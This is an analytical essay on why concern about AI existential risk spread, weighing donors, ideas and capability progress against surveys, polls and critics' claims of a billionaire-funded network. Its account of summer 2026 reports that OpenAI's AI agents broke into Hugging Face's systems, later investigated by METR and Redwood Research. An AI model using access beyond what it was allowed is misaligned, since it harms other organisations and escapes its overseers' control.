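Anyone who studies only donors will find that belief came first, because people rarely give millions to prevent a danger they don't believe in. Grant databases don't include the rich people who read Yudkowsky and were unconvinced. If 500 rich technologists met the argument and each had a 1% chance of becoming a donor, about five would give, all of them sincere. Their stories would make the argument look powerful even though it had not persuaded the other 495.

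The same calculation shows how money matters even when every donor is sincere. With 500 rich readers, the chance of finding at least one donor is over 99%. With 50, it is about 40%. A weakly persuasive idea is far more likely to find a donor where and when there are many new fortunes, as McCarthy and Zald would expect. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument that donors were persuaded before they paid can't show how strong the ideas were.

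Karnofsky before 2014 and Amodei in 2011 are among the few people whose rejection of the argument is documented. Karnofsky rejected it because too few experts supported it and a wide range of people found it silly. If other potential donors reacted the same way, the endorsements of 2014 and 2015 probably mattered at least as much as the original texts. Later donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried are little help with this question because the field already had famous supporters and institutes when they found it.

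Tallinn and Karnofsky may also remember their reasoning as neater than it was. They moved among people who prize good reasoning, where it is flattering to have found no flaw in an argument. Karnofsky asked himself whether he had held out for bad reasons, such as wanting to avoid low-status people. He did not feel that he had, but he knew of no good way to check. He may also have been biased towards agreeing, since by 2016 agreeing with effective altruists meant agreeing with his closest colleagues.

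His account is still the most reliable of the four. It matches what he wrote in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and he gives more credit to other people's reactions than to his own reasoning, which someone trying to look clever wouldn't do. The 2011 transcript confirms how worried Tallinn was before he gave large sums, but the claim that a year of reading made him worried rests on his own later account.

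## What researchers and the public say changed their minds

A small number of donors built the field, and some of them left letters and essays. Most people who took jobs in it, wrote papers for it or came to worry about AI left no such record. The best evidence about them comes from surveys, in which people often explain decisions they made years earlier.

### What newcomers credit

Open Philanthropy was paying to bring more people into the field, so it had a practical reason to ask how others had entered it. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future should be a priority, and AI risk is one of their main causes. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good.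 They were an unusual group, and 61% had studied at one of the world's 15 top-ranked universities.

Respondents listed everything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four that mattered most. Nearly half of the 867 answers had a clear link to effective altruism or related communities such as LessWrong. The rest included supportive families and medical school. Among answers that named a specific influence, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, particular people 30%, books and other texts 15%, and local groups and online forums 10%.

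The 15% for texts may understate the influence of ideas, because organisations and friends mostly pass on ideas. A student who reads Bostrom because a careers adviser recommended him may credit the adviser. The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer ranked alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Open Philanthropy funded some of the organisations on its list, so their high score gives some support to the money explanation too. Open Philanthropy could also see who had written each answer, which may have led people to speak more favourably of its grantees.

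The survey can't show how much any of this mattered compared with AI progress. Rose asked in detail about 34 influences, all of them organisations, texts or meeting places. Someone who joined because of a Go match would have had to mention it unprompted, and Rose would probably have put that answer in the same category as answers like "my mom". The dates help a little, since Open Philanthropy reports that half the respondents had met these ideas by 2015, before the Go match. Their median age at the time was 20. Someone they knew played a part in 36% of first encounters, but no single person had introduced more than two of them.

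The EA Survey is larger, and anyone in the movement can take it. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents for the 2024 edition. Asked where they first heard of EA, 17.9% named someone they knew, 15.8% named 80,000 Hours and 12.7% a book, article or blog post. Ten years earlier, LessWrong had been the most common answer, at 39.1%, and 80,000 Hours had been in the low single digits. Recruits who had once often found EA through a forum full of essays were now more often finding it through an organisation with staff. Some of the change reflects who shared the survey, because the 80,000 Hours share falls to 11.5% when the people it referred to the survey are excluded.

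The survey's analysts also sorted 1,196 accounts of first contact by whether anyone had been trying to recruit. In 31% of cases someone had, for instance through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24% the person came across something effective altruists had made, and in the remaining 45% neither was true. Donors can pay directly for recruitment, so they may account for about a third of these introductions, or more if some of the other introductions came from friends who had themselves come in through an advertisement.

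These findings concern effective altruism, many of whose members work on poverty or animal welfare. Survey respondents' average rating of AI risk has risen since 2015, but Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 cause prioritization* warns that people focused on present-day causes may have dropped out while longtermists joined. If so, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

AI safety training programmes ask their alumni similar questions. MATS received responses from 123 alumni in 2025 and warned that engaged and successful people were the most likely to respond. In a *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another, who had founded the research group Timaeus, answered the same question with "Very hard to say". An evaluation of one introductory course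 found that 105 participants began working on AI safety afterwards, but estimated that only about 20 did so because of the course.

A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentioned a detailed survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'". That question matters most for the ideas explanation, but the commenter offered the results only in private.

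### Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

The best-known researchers to change their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Both had encountered arguments about the dangers of AI years before they acted on them.

In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect general AI before 2070. He was gloomy about how governments would use it, but he continued his research. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

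Geoffrey Hinton said the new language models changed his mind. They had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew far more than any person, which suggested to him that they might have a better way of learning. Thousands of copies could also each learn something different and share it instantly, which people can't do.

That is a capability explanation, and the 2015 article confirms that his timeline had been long. But expecting clever machines soon is frightening only to someone who thinks they might be hostile or hard to control. Hinton also argued, as Bostrom had in *Superintelligence*, that a clever machine would tend to seek control because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it. His explanation therefore depends on both the progress and the idea, which had been available to him for years without much effect.

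Bengio's case is similar. In 2019 he took part in an online debate with Stuart Russell and LeCun about whether machines would seek power, but he made the danger a main concern only after ChatGPT. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He had thought human-level AI was many decades away, but now thought it might be a few years or a couple of decades away. He later wrote that he should have faced the danger sooner, and that it is hard for a researcher to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

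People rarely invent a confession like that to look good. But it implies that colleagues who disagree are protecting their self-respect, which may be too convenient an explanation for converts. LeCun, for example, dismissed the danger even though he had seen the same models and knew the same arguments.

Hinton and Bengio are still worried. In September 2026 they co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with others including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper takes up a version of the old argument about machines that improve themselves.

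On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and several hundred others. The center said that people found it hard to voice such worries, and that it wanted to show how many others shared them. Karnofsky had noticed the same reluctance among researchers ten years earlier.

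The signatures don't show when or why each person came to agree. Russell had been worried for years, and signing took little effort. Open Philanthropy's grant to the center that year may have helped pay the staff who organised the statement, but it doesn't explain why Hinton was willing to sign.

### Whether fear rose as timelines shortened

Two famous men may not be typical of AI researchers. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Her results can be used to test the capability explanation. If progress is what frightens researchers, they should give higher odds of catastrophe as they come to expect powerful AI sooner.

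Respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 2016 survey asked a slightly different risk question, which was how likely such machines were to have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial press.

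| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by | Years away | Median risk | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% | 72% |

The most informative comparison is between the second survey, which closed in August 2022, and the third, which ran in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between them. Researchers moved their forecast date 12 years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk did not change.

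The median risk estimate doubled in 2024, but that exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that this share was between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording. So fear did rise as timelines shortened, but only slightly and late.

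A defender of the capability explanation can object that the survey question has no deadline. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster whenever powerful AI arrives has no reason to change that number when she expects it sooner, though the earlier date may still matter a great deal to her. A 40-year-old in 2016 would have expected powerful AI at age 85, while a 40-year-old in 2024 would have expected it at 58. The surveys measure how dangerous people think AI is, and shorter timelines may mostly have made the same danger feel more urgent.

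If so, researchers' support for safety research should have grown as the expected date came closer, but most of the growth came earlier. The share who wanted society to give it more priority grew by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date hardly moved, and by only 3 points over the next two years, when the date came forward by 17 years. The early rise followed the Go match, *Concrete Problems*, GPT-3 and the first large grants, and the surveys can't separate their effects. The small later rise somewhat understates the growth in support, because respondents were asked whether they wanted more research than was being done at the time, and by 2024 much more was being done.

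Not everyone trusts these surveys. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% of those invited had answered, and that researchers who didn't care about AI risk probably hadn't opened the email. Only about 10% answered the next survey. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote partly because she thinks misunderstandings have made it look weaker than it is. If the same sort of people ignore the invitation every time, the levels could be wrong and the trend still right. But it is harder to assume that the same sort of people are ignoring it when the response rate is falling and the survey went from two publication venues to six in 2023.

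The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2024, researchers' median date for when all occupations could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than their median date for all tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same problem across expert surveys. Asking the same question each time makes the answers comparable, but it doesn't tell us which wording captures what researchers expect.

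Survey results depend just as much on who answers. At a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or something similar at 40–60% before the event began, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023. The organisers attributed much of the gap to the kind of person who attends such events. Surveys of EA members or MATS alumni have the same selection problem.

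AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect the incidents of 2026. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small and the question is new, so these results can't be compared with the earlier figures. Some people who had worked on the problem for years became more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

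### Public opinion

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and stayed at about 50% through 2025.

The jump in public concern came while millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time, as the capability explanation predicts, but also while Hinton and others were giving interviews about extinction. Pew's question doesn't separate these causes, and someone worried only about her job would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. But public concern had stopped rising by the time the number of safety papers rose sharply in 2024, so growing public alarm can't have driven that increase.

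Polls about extinction word the question in different ways, so a trend is hard to see. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a mid-September 2026 Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. David Shor's polling that month, relayed by Mowshowitz, found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival.

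A rise from 53% to 64% in a year would be large, but much of it could come from differences in wording. People can call a risk moderate without thinking the disaster likely, and "could pose a threat" is easier to agree with than "will destroy". Both later polls were also taken during the uproar around Coxon's resignation. The earlier poll is more useful for judging the accusation that effective altruists manufactured the alarm of September 2026, because eleven months earlier a majority had already told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

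Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, so the public didn't simply get its pessimism from them either. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Voters fear AI, but it isn't their main concern. Even after its sudden rise in Shor's ranking, it was only about level with crime.

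### Believing in a risk and working on it

In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many Americans evidently fear the technology and use it anyway. Similarly, about half of the researchers surveyed in late 2024 put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more safety research. But only about 4% of papers at the leading conferences that year were about safety.

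People who agree that the risk exists do not necessarily think about it much. Portfolio also describes a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

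These gaps fit McCarthy and Zald's view that resources matter more than discontent. If half of AI researchers already take the risk seriously, persuading more of them may do less for the field than giving those already persuaded a job or a publishable problem. The view would also explain how safety papers could multiply while researchers' estimates of the risk barely moved. The surveys don't prove this, because nobody has followed the researchers who took the risk seriously but stayed out of the field and asked what stopped them.

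People who work on AI safety have reasons to tell their stories in a certain way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. He may be right, but anyone who works for an AI company and believes AI might kill everyone needs a reason like that to stay. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

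Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members are over-represented. But there may also be a bias toward understating fear. Coxon wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express more fear in private.

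## The charge of a billionaire-funded network, and the replies

Critics of the AI safety field give little weight to its members' own accounts of how they came to worry about AI. They argue that the worry spread because a few billionaires paid for the organisations, the experts and much of the publicity. In 2023 the complaint was mainly about who paid the salaries of congressional staff. By the autumn of 2026, critics were alleging that a network had planned the public alarm over AI.

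Both sides agree that rich donors pay for most of the field, but they disagree about what effect the money had. The donors publish much of the evidence for their share of the funding.

### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made a detailed early version of the charge in October 2023. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts' salaries while they work in government. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

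Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks, giving $15.5 million to RAND in April and May 2023 and $97 million over several years to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a licensing proposal that he said he had shown to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the proposal wasn't final, and that no funder could influence its conclusions.

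Politico named offices, dates and sums, so its reporting is good evidence of access, but it is weaker evidence of influence. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already frightened. Congress also did not set up the licensing system.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer them to particular offices. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

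Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. That objection applies whatever the fellows believed. Zwetsloot defended the fellowships by arguing that Congress has too few technical experts of its own and needs some to avoid being overpowered by company lobbyists. If he is right, the shortage also explains why $3 million could matter so much, since a single fellow may be the only person in the office who understands the subject.

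Luke Muehlhauser, who moved from MIRI to run Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, has answered critics who say the foundation funds only one side. He wrote that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic AI risk, and that good applicants were scarcer than money. To show that grantees were free to attack AI companies, he posted a colleague's list of examples, then conceded that it wrongly included two journalists at a publication the foundation had never funded. He also wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. Critics could cite that as an admission, though most policy work is done the same way.

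### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and culture, has compiled lists of hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that she had concluded that much of the groups' money comes from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She estimated their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and called the result a top-down movement. The total is plausible, since recorded grants totaled about $1.2 billion by the end of 2025.

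David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, built on her work in November 2025. He called the groups a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claimed that their money had bought a worldwide publicity campaign. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Neither the total nor the poll supports the claim about publicity. Most of the recorded money paid for research and training, and China and America differ in so many ways that a gap between them can't be credited to a few donors. Tracking one country over time is a better test. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants doubled in 2025, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. Perhaps the share would have fallen without the grants, but concern rose before most of the money came.

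An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". This answers the accusation of hostility to technology, but not the complaint that one foundation has so much influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about, and that rich people agreeing with a claim is not an argument against it.

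Critics have since produced larger totals. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, counted $5.9 billion over six years. That figure includes left-of-centre political causes and other grantmaking, so it isn't a total for AI safety.

The accusation of buying publicity fits 2026 better than 2023, because by then safety groups had begun to pay for it openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while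 one video it paid someone else to make got 1.6 million. Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

Money can buy an audience, but persuading it is harder. ControlAI sponsored an episode of a science show by the popular YouTuber Hank Green, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. Green himself told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The Seismic Foundation, which markets AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI.

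Critics make a similar claim about journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund. Tarbell pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports and places salaried fellows in large newsrooms. The newsletter concedes that nobody has found orders to reporters, but argues that choosing which reporters to pay is enough to shape coverage. Tarbell replies that its donors have no involvement, that independent judges score the applications and that its staff never see a story before publication. The choice of reporters could still shape coverage, but The Dossier doesn't compare the funded articles with what other reporters at the same papers wrote about AI, which would be needed to measure the effect.

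### Fear as a business strategy

Another version of the charge concerns the AI companies more than the philanthropists. On this view, companies exaggerate the danger of AI so that governments will require licences or tests, which large companies could afford and new ones couldn't. This would be a form of regulatory capture, the economists' term for an industry getting its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

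Suppose a testing regime costs every developer $20 million a year. According to Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026), Anthropic was on course for annual revenue of more than $100 billion in September 2026. The tests would cost about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million a year.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who worries about AI's present harms, made this argument to Politico in 2023. She said licensing would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also feared that talk of extinction would take up Congress's limited attention and leave none for bias, misinformation or privacy. Concern about extinction didn't push those subjects out of research, where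 AI ethics kept its share of conference papers while safety grew, but Congress may be different.

Writers on the left have also attacked the donors' philosophy. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build.

Investors have also accused Anthropic of using safety warnings for business gain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks, collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating it and had "an agenda". That October he accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for official tests of new models, which he said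 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. He compared it to queueing at the driving licence office. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Anthropic sells the kind of models it warns about and casts suspicion on competitors that publish their models for anyone to use. Sacks and Wilcox had interests of their own too, since Sacks invests in technology companies and Wilcox was arguing for Anthropic's rivals.

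Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would burden only the companies that build them, and so help smaller firms. Whether he or Raji is right depends on where the rules start to apply. If they cover only models above a certain size, a small start-up would pay nothing, but a company trying to grow into a competitor of OpenAI would have to pay just as it became a threat.

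Some facts fit the business theory badly. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Mowshowitz argues that if companies were using fear as marketing, they would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and the most worried employees would not need to resign to speak. This is reasonable evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about the companies, because a firm that profits from warnings might still want its chief executive to control the wording.

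Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping the laboratories is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he also thought many of them were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose rules that would really hurt those companies. That would produce some of the same results as regulatory capture without anyone intending them. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and also profit from the remedy, so proving one motive would not disprove the other.

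### Six events in the summer of 2026

The Stanford Review makes the most specific accusation, that effective altruists used a security incident in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. It bases this on a sequence of events and on ties between the people involved. The dates in the table come from the Review, except the date of Jacob Coxon's resignation, which comes from the conservative writer known as DataRepublican.

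| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose decision it was |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The two companies |
| 23 July | Representative Ted Lieu introduces an AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte an amended FRONTIER Act | A Democrat and a Republican |
| 28 July | 1,300 employees of leading American laboratories sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development | The signatories, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI |
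| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation of the break-in | The two groups, and OpenAI, which let them in |
| 8 September | Coxon leaves Anthropic and warns of catastrophe | Coxon, with help from journalists and allies |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agree | The heads of four rival companies |

The whole sequence took 53 days. Someone may have planned it, or each event may have given people a reason for the next. The order of events would be the same either way, but planners would have started preparing before 21 July.

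A network would have needed control of OpenAI's own systems to arrange the break-in, and the Review doesn't claim that one arranged it. It calls the break-in a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists exploited.

Two days is not long to write a bill, so Lieu or someone else may already have had a draft. Obernolte was amending an existing bill. The Review points out that Anthropic is Lieu's second-largest campaign contributor and Obernolte's largest. Those donations could have helped the company get the two congressmen to listen. But a company that cares about AI law would give to members who already work on it, and the Review cites no evidence that Anthropic wrote or asked for either bill.

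The letter was an organised effort, and it openly credited the nonprofits that helped. The nonprofits could supply the wording and the mailing list, but they also needed 1,300 people willing to criticise their own industry. Some of those people may have entered it through years of field-building, since The Philadelphia Inquirer describes donor-funded work that created a pipeline of talent into the laboratories. A foundation that pays for training in 2021 may make a letter in 2026 possible, but that doesn't mean it planned the letter.

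The best evidence of coordination concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his post appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Wilcox says a communications firm, DEY, had been seeking interviews for Coxon.

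People therefore planned the launch of Coxon's post. But journalists often agree to hold an interview until an announcement, and a man with no followers has an obvious reason to seek help. The evidence points to days of preparation, not to planning since before July. It doesn't show that he was insincere or that Anthropic knew. His post attacked Anthropic, which would be a strange way to help a company about to sell shares. A critic can reply that the post made Amodei's essay more persuasive four days later. To show that Amodei and Coxon had worked together, the critic would need a message or a payment connecting them, and the Review offers neither.

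The agreement of Amodei's rivals is even harder to attribute to a network of effective altruists. Sam Altman's company had backed political groups that called safety advocates "doomers", and the Review reports no ties between the movement and Altman, Musk or Hassabis. Lawmakers and the public also needed little persuading. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites a poll published in March, four months before the break-in, in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down.

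A smaller claim remains, which is that advocates who had worried for years about an accident of this kind were ready when one happened, and they used it. This fits McAdam's political process model. Grants had paid for much of that readiness, including the two groups that investigated the break-in. Without the grants, OpenAI would still have had an embarrassing incident to disclose, but the public would probably have had no independent account of it by August. Money had a real effect here, as a multiplier.

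### What a map of ties can show

The Review's other evidence is a network. Mapping networks is a standard method in the social sciences. Researchers treat people and organisations as points and draw a line between any two linked by something such as a grant, a job or a board seat. The map can show who has access to whom, who depends on the same donor, and who connects otherwise separate groups.

Shared funding matters even if nobody conspires. Groups with the same donor may hesitate to criticise that donor, and they may all shrink if it stops giving. Their judgements are also not fully independent, so when two organisations with overlapping donors investigate an incident and agree, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had no donors in common.

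But a line on the map doesn't show whether the people it connects agreed with or influenced each other. A map drawn in 2011 would have joined Tallinn, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei because of their phone call about the Singularity Institute, though Karnofsky and Amodei were both sceptical on the call. Nor does a line show whether the tie or the belief came first. Donors choose people who already agree with them, and people join forums whose subject already interests them.

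Many of the ties the Review lists are weak. It counts former romantic partners and accounts on the EA Forum, which show little more than an interest in the movement's ideas. It notes that Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund ended in November 2022, more than a year before he took that job, so the grant is not evidence of a tie between him and the fund.

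In a small field, almost everyone has some tie to almost everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person in AI safety has a 30% chance of having each of five links to effective altruism: a past job, a grant, a forum account, a conference talk, and a friend or partner in the movement. If the links are independent, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a journalist who picked people from the field at random would find that most were "connected". Real links tend to cluster in the same people, which lowers the figure, but counting more kinds of links raises it.

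The Review started with people who took part in the events and then looked for their ties. A fair test would also look at people in the field who didn't take part. If the employees who signed the letter were much more closely tied to effective altruism than colleagues who declined to sign, that would suggest the ties mattered. Even then, shared belief could explain both the ties and the signatures.

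DataRepublican announced a separate map of the movement in autumn 2026 and explained the reasoning the night before releasing it. Much of the argument is philosophical. DataRepublican writes that effective altruists multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, so any chance of extinction above zero justifies almost any action, and they don't need to explain how the disaster would happen. This is a serious objection to arguments from tiny probabilities, but most of the people at issue think the chance is large. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of whom had no part in the movement, the median estimate of that chance was 10%.

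### One tie, checked

The Review connects Encode to effective altruism through two of Encode's funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It says Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both.

This is roughly right for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although its advisers choose the grants and Moskovitz is now a large donor too.

It is wrong for the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn was one of several founders, and the president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn also doesn't appear to be its main funder, since the cryptocurrency gift it received in 2021 was several times larger than all his published gifts to AI safety combined.

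The corrected tie is weaker but still exists, since Encode took money from an institute that Tallinn helped found. The mistake matters because Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic. If he also ran both of Encode's funders, an Anthropic investor would seem to be behind the group that supported the July letter and whose lawyer promoted Coxon's post. That would fit the story of a plan to benefit Anthropic.

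Tegmark, who does lead the institute, signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" in November, according to the Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of MIRI and the leaders of ControlAI signed it too. The Dossier, which is hostile to all of them, describes two camps, one that trusts Anthropic to build advanced AI and one that wants nobody to build it. The November statement isn't evidence of what its signatories were doing in September. But by November, people who appear close together on the Review's kind of map were in open conflict over the main question, and the map would look the same whether they were allies or opponents.

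### The backlash and the memo

Trump's officials responded to the calls for a slowdown within days. According to Singer, the first public claim that effective altruism lay behind Amodei's appeal came on 15 September, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on Fox News that the appeal came from a deeply rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called the risk from AI a hoax, and Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir compared concern with safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE.

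The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained was circulating in the White House that same month. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their ties "the Anthropic knot". The central tie is real, because Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. Much of the rest of the memo is about abortion, veganism and shrimp, which the adviser did not directly connect to Dario Amodei.

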